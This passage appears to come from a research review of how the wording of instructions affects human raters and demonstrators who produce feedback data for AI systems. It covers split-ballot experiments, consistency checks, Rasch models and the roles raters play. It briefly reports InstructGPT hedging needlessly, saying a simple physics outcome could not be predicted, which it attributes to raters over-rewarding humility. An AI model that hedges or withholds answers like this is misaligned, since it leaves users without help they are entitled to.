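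Xing found slight inconsistency of this kind in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the results couldn't fit any single ranking score, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). Attention may not be the cause, because the votes came from many people judging different prompts.

Raters who go by partial return will undervalue a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters who see only one turn of a conversation make a similar mistake by favoring complete but presumptuous answers. To avoid this, they simulated a user's answer to each question and the chatbot's next reply, then labeled the question by whether that reply gave the user what they wanted. Chatbots trained on these labels scored about 4 to 5 points higher on a measure of how well their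 answers matched what different users meant, and were better at deciding when a question was necessary. Because the users were all simulated, the study doesn't show how much seeing the next turn would change human raters' choices. Clarifying questions remain rare in practice, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), a paper on resolving vague requests.

### Allowing for what people missed

An algorithm can consider several possible choice sets and weigh them by how likely they are, instead of picking one. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, do this for drivers. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may have accepted the risk or may not have noticed the ice. Their method estimates which objects a driver tends to ignore by adding up the probability of the route under each possible set of noticed objects. With 1,000 simulated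 drivers, it estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the drivers usually paid attention to parked cars anyway.

The same approach helps with the clarifying question. The table shows the probability the algorithm assigns to hypothesis 2, that asking is no better than giving a long answer, when the demonstrator never asks.

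| What the algorithm assumes | After 1 demonstration | After 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator always considered asking | 70% | 98.6% |
| A 50% chance that they considered it, separately for each prompt | 57% | 81% |
| A 50% chance that they considered it every time, and otherwise never | 57% | 56% |
| They never considered it | 50% | 50% |

The third assumption suits an instruction sheet that hides the same option on every prompt. A demonstrator who considered asking a question would probably have asked at least once in five prompts, so a longer run of replies without a question more strongly suggests that the demonstrator never considered it. The algorithm then avoids wrongly inferring that asking is bad, but it still doesn't learn whether asking is good.

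A learning algorithm can't tell from choices alone which options a person considered. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026), an economics paper, notes that attention can explain any pattern of choices if there are no limits on which options people might have considered, because each person may have considered only the option they chose. Researchers therefore need further assumptions or other data. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) proposes using a person's past choices as a stand-in for the options they considered. A demonstrator who has asked clarifying questions before can evidently think of them. But past replies written under the same instructions may lack the same options as the current ones.

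Recent robotics methods correct for narrower kinds of limitation. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) allows that a person may have meant to do something close to what they did, but a clarifying question isn't a small variation on a short answer. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to estimate how close it was to finishing a task instead of copying the movements of someone using an awkward joystick. It finished in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for a robot that copied. This works because even a clumsy demonstration ends with the task done, whereas a short answer based on a wrong guess about what the user meant doesn't give the algorithm a correct endpoint to work toward.

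## How to detect wording effects

A developer who suspects the wording affected people's choices has to collect data beyond those choices. Only a randomized comparison of wordings can prove that the wording changed the answers. Other methods prove less about causes, but they can show whether raters had firm views, understood the criterion as intended, or missed an option.

### Comparing two wordings at random

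In a split-ballot experiment, a developer writes two versions of a labeling task that differ in one respect, such as using the word "complete" in place of "helpful". Each rater gets one version at random and keeps it throughout, because someone who sees both may guess the purpose and try to answer consistently. Both groups judge the same items in shuffled order. The developer decides in advance which answers to compare and when to exclude a rater, since the wording may affect who fails an attention check.

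The experiment also has to be large enough. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of raters expected to give a certain answer under each wording. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments needed per wording is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The largest gap in hate-speech labels in the five-screen experiment was roughly 27% versus 33%. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 911 judgments per wording (7.84 × 0.4182 / 0.0036).

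Fifty judgments from one rater are not independent, because that person's habits affect all of them. If each rater judges m items and the correlation between one rater's answers is ρ, the developer has to multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table uses ρ = 0.05.

| Items per rater | Judgments per wording | Raters per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 911 | 911 |
| 10 | about 1,320 | 133 |
| 50 | about 3,140 | 63 |
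| 200 | about 9,980 | 50 |

Giving each rater more items soon stops reducing the number of raters needed. The developer needs at least 46 raters per wording however many items each one judges. The correlation matters just as much, since at 0.10 the 50-item design would need 108 raters per wording. In the van experiment, nine people gave more than 430 answers to each question, but with a correlation of 0.05 these would provide only as much information as about 130 independent answers.

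A split-ballot experiment can be run without extra labels because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, different raters can see different versions of tasks they would do anyway. To test wording alone, the versions must mean the same thing. They consider "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" equivalent, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second version adds a criterion. They estimate that a skilled person could write 1,000 equivalent pairs in two to four hours, which seems optimistic at less than 15 seconds per pair. A developer testing the main question raters answer needs only one good alternative.

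The comparison can miss an effect that pushes people in opposite directions. If the word "complete" makes 20 of 100 raters switch to the finished letter and another 20 switch away from it, the totals stay the same. Even when the totals change, the developer needs other methods to find out why.

### Asking the same person again

Consistency checks test whether there was a firm view behind an answer at all. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types:

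| Type of answer | What produces it | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but has to answer | Wildly different scores for the same trivial item | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
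| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task or isn't paying attention | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the instrument or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The person holds a view, perhaps a loose one | Scores stay much the same | Train on it |

They propose checking whether a person gives the same answer at a later date, under an equivalent wording, and when the two replies swap places. The basic measure is the same each time:

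consistency = matching pairs of answers / all pairs of answers.

On a 100-point scale, two scores can count as matching if they are within 15 points of each other. One interpretation links low consistency over time to non-attitudes, low consistency across wordings to constructed preferences, and low consistency across orders to people taking shortcuts. Another check is whether someone's answers to different items about the same value correlate.

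One recommendation for routine work is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, until each rater has 15 to 20 repeats. That is enough to identify raters who answer at random, but too few to measure how consistent the others are. If a developer keeps only raters who give the same answer on at least 15 of 20 repeated two-way choices, about 2% of raters who answer at random would pass, but about 20% of raters who are normally 80% consistent would fail.

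Few researchers give annotators the same item twice to check whether their answers change. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier answers. One experienced researcher they interviewed didn't know that anyone had ever checked this.

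Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets, PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful users' requests were. The researchers counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). However, only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved exactly the same prompt and reply, so some people may have scored the replies differently because the replies were different. In an appendix, the researchers used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and found a rate of 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs count as repeats.

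The strictest test covered 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They put all 18 cases of small talk in the non-attitude group and see this as support for the taxonomy. But they had used the content of each exchange to classify it, so this pattern is partly a result of their method.

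PluriHarms studied seven pairs of requests and classified three as equivalent. For these three, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5% for questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for instructions to manipulate a nuclear reactor. One person gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. A single researcher had judged them equivalent, though one was for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms" and the other was for ways to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably think the first sounds more like sabotage.

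These tests also changed the text people judged, not the question they answered. For a follow-up survey of 15 people, the researchers prepared two versions of a question, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?", but they did not report the effect of the wording separately.

### Does filtering remove error or people?

The 18.6% of harm verdicts that changed when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters came from PluriHarms and a different measure, which uses no repeated items. They sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

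inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores.

A low ratio means the rater scored requests on the same theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference.

Harm scores from the half of raters with the lower ratios averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper's abstract presents the full difference as the shift caused by filtering. The researchers also simulated verdicts by drawing five raters at a time. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 17 requests are the 18.6%, the calculation covered only about 91 requests.

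Careful judgment can also produce the same high ratio as inconsistency. Suppose one rater gives every request about weapons a 90 and every request about privacy a 20. A second rater gives a 10 to a question about a weapon's history and a 90 to a request for building instructions, and also judges privacy requests case by case. The first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1, the same as if she had scored at random, so a filter based on the ratio would keep the first rater and remove the second.

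This kind of filtering could therefore remove a viewpoint as well as errors. The raters with higher ratios were more permissive, so a chatbot trained without them would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't remove mainly one social group, but it could still remove people who share a view about harm. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' scores significantly better than models of the consensus, so at least some of the disagreement was stable and personal. All the raters were in the United States, so their range of views was probably narrower than the world's.

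Filtering on exact repeats is safer, because few defensible views would lead a rater to score the same greeting both 10 and 100. A developer should still check which opinions the filter removes along with the unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

### Catching a steady misreading

Consistency checks won't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring". She will give the same answers a month later, and also when the question is reworded to ask how well the reply "assists the user". Her answers reflect a genuine preference, but they measure how reassuring the reply is, which is not what the developer meant by "helpful".

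Test designers look for this problem with *differential item functioning*, a check on whether a question works differently for different groups after allowing for their overall level. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses a simple version. The researchers estimated how difficult each exam question was for two groups of students separately, put both sets of estimates on a common scale, and tested whether any question's difficulty differed by more than chance would explain. A group that knows less will score lower on most questions, so the warning sign is a question where the gap between the groups is unusually large or small compared with the other questions.

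For raters, the equivalent of knowing less is being stricter. A hypothetical example shows why raw percentages can mislead. Two groups judge the same replies on three criteria:

| Criterion | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Group B's odds compared with group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 67% | Half |
| Clear | 70% | 54% | Half |
| Helpful | 60% | 60% | The same |

Group B is stricter than group A on every criterion except "helpful", on which the groups appear to agree. Given that strictness, only about 43% of group B's answers on "helpful" should have been yes if the criterion worked the same way for both groups. Group B may be counting something as help that group A isn't.

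Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply the same idea to individual raters, using a Rasch model, a type of formula from educational testing. Their raters labeled online comments by answering ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible answers. For two neighboring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model says

log(odds of the more hateful answer) = θ − δ − α − τ − μ.

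Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a hateful answer to that question, α is the rater's general severity (in this model, a severe rater is less likely to give a hateful answer), and τ is the size of the step between the two answers. The last term, μ, adjusts for one rater on one question. If μ is clearly different from zero, the rater answers that question differently than their other answers would predict.

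Sachdeva and Boudol compared ratings by nine language models with a scale built from human ratings. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 had a significant adjustment. All nine models tended to apply the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers predicted. They were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. After reading the largest disagreements, the researchers concluded that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did and the general label more broadly. The researchers could use the numbers to choose which questions to examine, but they had to read examples to find out what had gone wrong.

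The same model can measure the effect of layout. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the odds of a more hateful answer fell significantly for four of the nine models, by 24% to 46%.

Comparing groups reveals a misreading only if it is more common in one group than another. If a third of raters misunderstand "helpful" but are spread evenly across ages, countries and political views, comparisons along those lines won't reveal the problem. One remedy is to compare the two halves of a split-ballot experiment, which can show whether a new wording made raters stricter in general or changed how they used one criterion. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) suggests a way to choose wordings to test. It used language models to predict which exam questions would work differently for different groups, then identified the words associated with those predictions. Such words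 still need testing, because they may simply be common in questions that are difficult for another reason.

### Dividing disagreement by its source

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a broader way to analyze disagreement. They start from the usual assumption that each item has one correct label. Annotator i's label for item j on occasion t is then

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ,

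where μⱼ is the true label and ε is everything that gets in the way. They divide ε into three parts:

εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

The first part, βⱼ, comes from the item, such as a sentence that anyone would find ambiguous. The second, ρᵢ, comes from the person, who may be strict or poorly informed. The third, σᵢⱼₜ, comes from the occasion and includes the effects of tiredness and distraction. Since labels are usually categories, the researchers add these parts on a hidden scale and convert the total into the probability of each label, much as a reward model converts a difference in scores into a probability.

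Some tasks have no single right answer, so the framework also allows each person to have their own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ.

The new term, δᵢⱼ, is the difference between one person's settled reading of an item and the common reading. If one rater thinks a reply's clarifying question helps the tenant and another thinks it wastes time, they have different δs for that reply, though neither has made a mistake by their own standard.

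To demonstrate the framework, Chew and colleagues used a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was. The second round lets researchers compare a label with the group's verdict and with its author's later opinion.

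Errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the hidden scale) than between annotators (0.30) when they were judged against the label the group found most convincing. When they were judged against each annotator's own later opinion, some annotators rejected far more of their earlier work than others did (1.19), and errors hardly varied between items (0.05).

The researchers then modeled whether one annotator would accept another's label:

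| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total listed |
|---|---|---|
| Who was judging | 1.16 | 49% |
| Which item it was | 0.94 | 40% |
| The pairing of labeler and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who had written the label | 0.02 | 1% |

A typical judge accepted a typical label about 90% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. The pairing shows that some people found certain colleagues' reasoning more convincing than others did. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits individual truths better than a single shared one.

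This conclusion seems too strong. Items mattered almost as much as judges, and judges can differ in strictness without reading the sentences differently. In four of the pairings, people judged their own work, so a preference for their own explanations could have produced some of the effect. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared training or guidelines could also make certain annotators agree more often. Four annotators are too few to show much about how people vary in general. The estimate for occasions is weaker still because it compares two ways of counting errors in the same labels rather than labels from two different days.

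The framework also can't detect a wording effect if everyone sees the same wording. If the word "complete" moves every rater toward finished letters, the shift becomes part of μⱼ and can be mistaken for the truth about the letters. A developer who assigned two wordings at random could add a term for the wording and another for its effect on particular items. The first would show whether one wording produces more favorable judgments overall, and the second whether it raises judgments of some kinds of reply more than others. Chew and colleagues suggest extending the framework to effects of task design but don't test this.

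### Finding the options people missed

All these methods analyze answers people gave. To find out what never occurred to them, a developer has to let them respond in their own words, preferably before they see a list of options. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) recommends starting with an open question to learn the range of possible answers. For example, before writing a survey on abortion, a researcher could ask a random sample of people which actions they would call abortion. Some might include emergency contraception, which the researcher might have left out.

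For AI feedback, the developer could show people the tenant's request and ask, "What are some different things a good reply could do?" The developer could randomly assign people to see "good", "helpful" or "complete" in that question. Counting how many people mention asking the tenant for more details would measure the effect on consideration sets much more directly than counting their votes. If the developer expected 40% to mention it under one wording and 20% under another, 79 people per wording, each giving one answer, would be enough.

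Someone who leaves out the clarifying question may have thought of it but assumed it wasn't allowed, like the survey respondents who perhaps considered the computer too minor an event to mention. To help tell whether people overlooked an option or ruled it out, the developer can show it to them after they finish their lists and ask whether the instructions permitted it. Those who answer no probably misunderstood the task, and those who answer yes are more likely to have overlooked the option. Asking "Did you consider this?" is less reliable, because an option can seem obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

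In a *think-aloud interview*, people say what they are thinking as they work. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes how a team used this method with five students while translating a questionnaire about explanations from AI systems. The students explained how they understood each question, and the team made minor changes to the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 interviews for important datasets. If a problem affects one rater in five, five interviews have a 67% chance of including at least one affected person, and 15 have a 96% chance. If it affects one rater in twenty, 20 interviews have only a 64% chance.

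Interviews therefore work well for discovering common problems but poorly for measuring how often they occur. To solve this, Schuman proposed the *random probe* in 1966, in which a random subset of respondents explain their answers to some closed questions in their own words. Because the subset is random, the results apply to the whole sample even though few people do the extra work. A labeling page could ask "What made you choose this reply?" and "What would have been better than either?" after one comparison in fifty.

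Asking people to explain their answers can reveal basic mistakes. Singer and Couper asked people whether they would take part in a survey and why. The explanations showed that the answers had been recorded backwards, with willing people marked as refusing. In another study, the researchers told respondents that they never tracked anyone's browsing, yet many who refused said they feared someone would tamper with their computers. The closed answers alone would not have shown that the reassurance had failed.

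Asking people to explain their answers can change what they think. In a Dutch web experiment described by Singer and Couper, half of the respondents had a text box for explaining their answers about immigrants, and this group expressed significantly more positive views. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 online workers judged the fairness of short texts, marked the words that had influenced them, and explained how their background had affected their judgment. The workers tended to slow down and consider other people's perspectives, and some changed their minds. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how large these changes were. Developers should keep answers from people who were asked to explain themselves separate from other answers until a comparison shows that asking made no difference.

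Software can record some of how raters work without interrupting them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they compared two replies. In about half of the comparisons, raters reread a reply, usually the one they went on to choose, but they rarely returned to the user's prompt. Mouse tracking could help a developer identify raters who never read part of the page, but it can't show whether they imagined a reply that wasn't there.

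### Why agreement can't reveal a shared omission

Many teams check their data mainly by measuring agreement between annotators. Agreement statistics compare the answers that people record, so an option that nobody thought of doesn't affect them. Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrators would write the tenant a letter and 40 would ask a clarifying question. Two demonstrators picked at random would take the same approach about half the time. If a new instruction sheet makes all of them forget about asking, they will all write the letter, and agreement will rise to 100% even though the data has become worse.

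Agreement can hide a shared misunderstanding, as Harvey and colleagues note. It can also hide a faulty answer scale. The nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested agreed well on whether comments called for violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect), but moving up a step on that question's five-answer scale didn't always require a more hateful comment.

Low agreement among annotators shows that there is a problem, but not what caused it. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five possible causes: the annotator ignored the instructions, the instructions are ambiguous, the item lacks necessary information, the answer depends on personal values, or the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI system standing in for a person whose preferences the team wanted. Retraining annotators helps when they ignored the instructions, but not when the instructions are ambiguous. Harvey and colleagues cite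 a 2025 study in which managers nonetheless blamed annotators for disagreement, rejecting large numbers of them and refusing to pay.

To find things that all its demonstrators leave out, a team can recruit people who haven't seen its instructions, give them only the tenant's message, and ask them to write the reply they think best. If a third of them ask when the heating failed and none of the regular demonstrators do, the instructions are a likely cause, and the team can test this with a split-ballot experiment.

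## How to control wording, and when steering is the purpose

Whether a developer should steer raters depends on whose judgment it wants to collect. Suppose a company tells raters to prefer short, formal replies. That instruction ruins the data if the company wants to learn how tenants like their letters written, but the company should include it if it has already decided that its chatbot should write that way.

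### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that developers often mix up. Under the *extension* model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every reply themselves. Under the *evidence* model, raters tell the designers something about the facts or about what a community believes. Under the *authority* model, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population. Each role calls for a different question:

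| Role | Example of a suitable question | What designers should do if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Overrule the rater |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Reconsider, since the rater may know better |
| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Accept that the community may not share their view |
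| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Normally follow the group's decision |

Authority is the hardest role to justify, because a single contractor has no special right to decide what a chatbot may do. Coyne argues that a group of raters can gain some authority, much like a small legislature, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

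The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. A company that wants raters to extend its own judgment can test them on items the designers have already labeled and drop anyone who answers differently. Under the authority model, the same test would remove people for disagreeing with the company, and those who remained would no longer represent the public.

One conversation can involve all three roles. If the letter to the landlord cites a legal deadline for repairs, raters who know housing law can supply evidence about whether the deadline is correct. The company can decide for itself how formal the letter should sound. If the tenant then asks whether the government should cap rents, Coyne would want a representative group to decide whether the chatbot takes a side. Coyne recommends collecting such judgments separately, with raters and instructions suited to each. This costs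 more, and somebody still has to decide which judgment takes priority when they conflict.

The example questions are based on philosophical argument and general findings about survey wording. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way raters approach their task, so we don't yet know whether asking about "company policy" makes people set their own views aside.

### InstructGPT's intended steering

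OpenAI was unusually open about using raters to extend its own judgment. "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study," Ouyang and colleagues wrote, because they had written the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. They also selected raters who agreed with them, looking for about 75% agreement when candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies. The replies that candidates wrote to sensitive requests had to average about 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale.

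The published instructions for the final evaluations settled many choices in advance. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, but raters could favor a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law. The instructions also told raters that a reply should not assume facts the user hadn't given, such as when the sender of an email is free. A rater who followed this rule would mark down the landlord letter with invented dates, whatever she thought of it.

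For borderline cases, however, the instructions asked raters which reply they would rather receive from an assistant. That question invites raters to use their own preferences instead of OpenAI's. When instructions leave the standard unclear, some raters may try to apply company policy, others their own values, and others what they think the community believes. Coyne calls this *fragmentation*. Raters may not notice that their standards differ. All 19 who answered an anonymous OpenAI survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but people can feel sure of a task and still differ about whose standard to apply.

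Intended steering can also go too far. OpenAI told raters to reward humility about what the model knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters had rewarded hedging too often and that the reward model had learned to do the same. If so, the instruction influenced raters as intended but set no limit on how much hedging to reward.

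The designers' own standard also changed. They revised the instructions partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure, so some early labels may reflect a standard they had abandoned by the end.

### Collecting one view or many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction for text labeling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, and ask dataset makers to choose between two approaches. In *prescriptive* annotation, dataset makers ask everyone to apply one view, which the guidelines spell out. A social media company needs this approach to enforce a policy. In *descriptive* annotation, they ask people for their own views so that researchers can study or model the differences, such as in what people find hateful.

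The researchers tested the contrast by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

| What people received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
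|---|---|---|
| Question about personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking people about "criteria" did not produce a common standard, even with a short definition. People given the short definition seem to have relied on their personal views, since they tended to disagree about the same posts as people who were asked for their personal views. The detailed guidelines did lead people to apply someone else's rule consistently.

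Both approaches are difficult. A prescriptive guideline needs an author who knows the subject and the data, and even a long one leaves gaps that people fill with their own judgment. Descriptive data may need dozens or hundreds of people per item to represent a population, and honest disagreement is hard to tell from a mistake. Röttger and colleagues think that choosing neither approach is the worst option, because the data then represent neither a clear rule nor an interpretable range of opinion.

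Prescriptive annotation suits the extension model, and descriptive annotation suits collecting evidence about a community. The authority model can use both. Coyne points out, for example, that in Collective Constitutional AI the language model that applies the public's principles extends the public's judgment instead of the designers'.

### Content rules presented as human preferences

Critics of RLHF object more to how companies describe the result than to the steering itself. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is part survey, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and part content moderation, because those judgments determine what a chatbot may say. But developers tell raters beforehand how to interpret "good" behavior, then filter out or average away their disagreements. The critics therefore think the data reflect a narrow set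 of values, although developers credit RLHF with learning human preferences.

Some rater instructions read like content rules. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which describes a safety training method for models that handle images and text, includes a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3. Raters must ignore safety, moral responsibility and any attempt to discourage harmful behavior, and they must give a 0 to a reply that lacks detail, even if it raises a safety concern. This sensibly separates helpfulness from safety, but the data wouldn't support a developer's later claim that "people find warnings unhelpful", because the raters weren't allowed to say otherwise.

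OpenAI's 2022 paper mostly avoids this criticism because it says whose preferences the model learned and denies that its raters are the right source of values for everyone. General claims about RLHF are often less careful. Dahlgren Lindström et al. (2025) note that AI companies and researchers often claim it makes models conform to "human values". Coyne calls a mismatch between the public description and the actual process *misattribution*. Misattribution can mislead readers and also shift responsibility. A company that credits a chatbot's behavior to "what people preferred" seems less responsible for it, even if the company wrote the rules that produced the preference.

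Giving raters fewer rules doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic mostly let its 2022 raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the resulting dataset, found poorly conceived categories and quality problems that can lead models to treat demographic groups differently in the name of safety. The raters' freedom may not have caused these faults, but it didn't prevent them. A developer who lets raters interpret a criterion still chooses the raters, the task title and the replies to be compared.

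### Changing values or only answers

One possible defense of steering raters is that it can change how they turn their values into a choice without changing the values themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they intended this with their questions and training in the van game. Similarly, an accountant can report revenue or profit from the same books, depending on what the client asks for.

The defense works for the van game because the researchers supplied the values, so asking about the drives couldn't change them. The experiment therefore can't show that people's own values stay fixed when someone asks them about honesty or harm.

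Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference on such subjects until they do the task. One person in their data scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem admirably balanced or annoyingly evasive, and the researchers suggest that the score depended on which impression came to mind. If they are right, there is no correct score for better wording to reveal, and asking the rater about either balance or evasion would help create the preference being measured.

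The same research also provides some evidence that preferences are stable. When people scored harmful requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and the rest differed by more. These comparisons varied the requests, not the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

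The defense is therefore strongest for easy comparisons and weakest for contested ones. Whether raters had an opinion beforehand hardly matters when they are applying a company's policy, but it matters a great deal when the company wants to report what people think. In that case, the company should say which question it asked, or ask several and report how far the answers differ.

### Which controls have been tested

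A developer who has decided whose judgment to collect can use several controls to reduce unwanted effects of wording. Survey researchers developed many of these controls, but few have been tested directly on people who provide feedback for AI.

| Control | Problem it addresses | Evidence from people who produce or label AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting | Misunderstood instructions | Common in practice, but no controlled test |
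| Definitions on screen | Misunderstood criteria | A test of length, but not of placement |
| Varied or rotated examples | Copying | Tests of varied examples, but not of rotation |
| Several wordings at random | Dependence on one phrase | Used to detect effects, but not tested as a remedy |
| "Neither" with free text | Missing options and forced choices | Tests of "don't know", but not of free text |
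| Criteria gathered from raters | Qualities the designers overlooked | No direct test of rubrics for raters |
| Rater training | Inconsistent use of a standard | Tests in simple games |
| Published instructions | Uncertainty about whose judgment the data contain | No test of its effect on labels |

### Piloting and definitions

Survey teams often spend weeks or months testing questions in interviews, then try them on a small group and check how long people take and how often they answer "don't know". Eckman, Plank and Kreuter expect the same process to improve labeling instructions, but they don't present this as an experimental result.

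The early weeks of a commercial data contract already serve as a kind of expensive pilot. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers data every week. The buyer uses the early batches to refine the task and expects to discard more of them than later ones. If the cost is spread evenly, each discarded week wastes about $83,000. Pausing to fix the instructions is difficult because vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, so it makes sense to interview a few raters before the contract starts. A developer who changes the wording later should record which version produced each label.

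People seldom open definitions behind links, so Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend putting any necessary definition in the question itself. They also recommend wording that an eighth grader can read. A 2026 course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter sets the limit at tenth grade, so the exact level is best treated as a rule of thumb.

The hate speech experiment suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a one-line definition, however prominent it is. But the guidelines that produced agreement were long, and people tend to skip long instructions. A reasonable compromise is to train raters on the full guidelines and keep the rule for the current question on screen. This takes up space and reading time. It also steers raters more strongly, so a developer who wants to know what raters themselves mean by "helpful" shouldn't define it for them.

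### Varying examples and questions

Because people concentrate on the examples they see, a varied set should include unusual but acceptable replies. This may lead to more mistakes, as it did in the paraphrasing experiment.

Rotation goes further by giving each demonstrator a different random selection of examples from a large pool. People will still copy, but they won't all copy the same thing. The developer has to write and check more examples and accept less uniform data. That makes rotation a poor choice for a task such as outlining surgical instruments, where everyone should produce the same result.

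Using several wordings at random applies the same idea to the question. Suppose the share of people who write a certain kind of reply under wording k is

shareₖ = p + wₖ + c.

Here p is the share who would write it without any instructions, wₖ is the effect of that particular wording, and c is the effect of everything the versions have in common. The average over all the wordings is then

average share = p + average of wₖ + c.

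If the individual effects are independent and vary around zero, using four wordings halves the typical error from w and using sixteen cuts it to a quarter, but adding wordings does not change c.

Suppose a developer asks demonstrators to answer a tenant who has no heating. A third are asked for a "helpful" reply, a third for a "complete" one, and a third for the "best" one, but all of them see the task title "Writing help". Because of that title, they don't think of the local council's housing office, which could order the repair.

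| Instruction | Writes a letter | Asks a question | Suggests the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| "Complete" | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| "Best" | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| **Average of the three** | **75%** | **25%** | **0%** |
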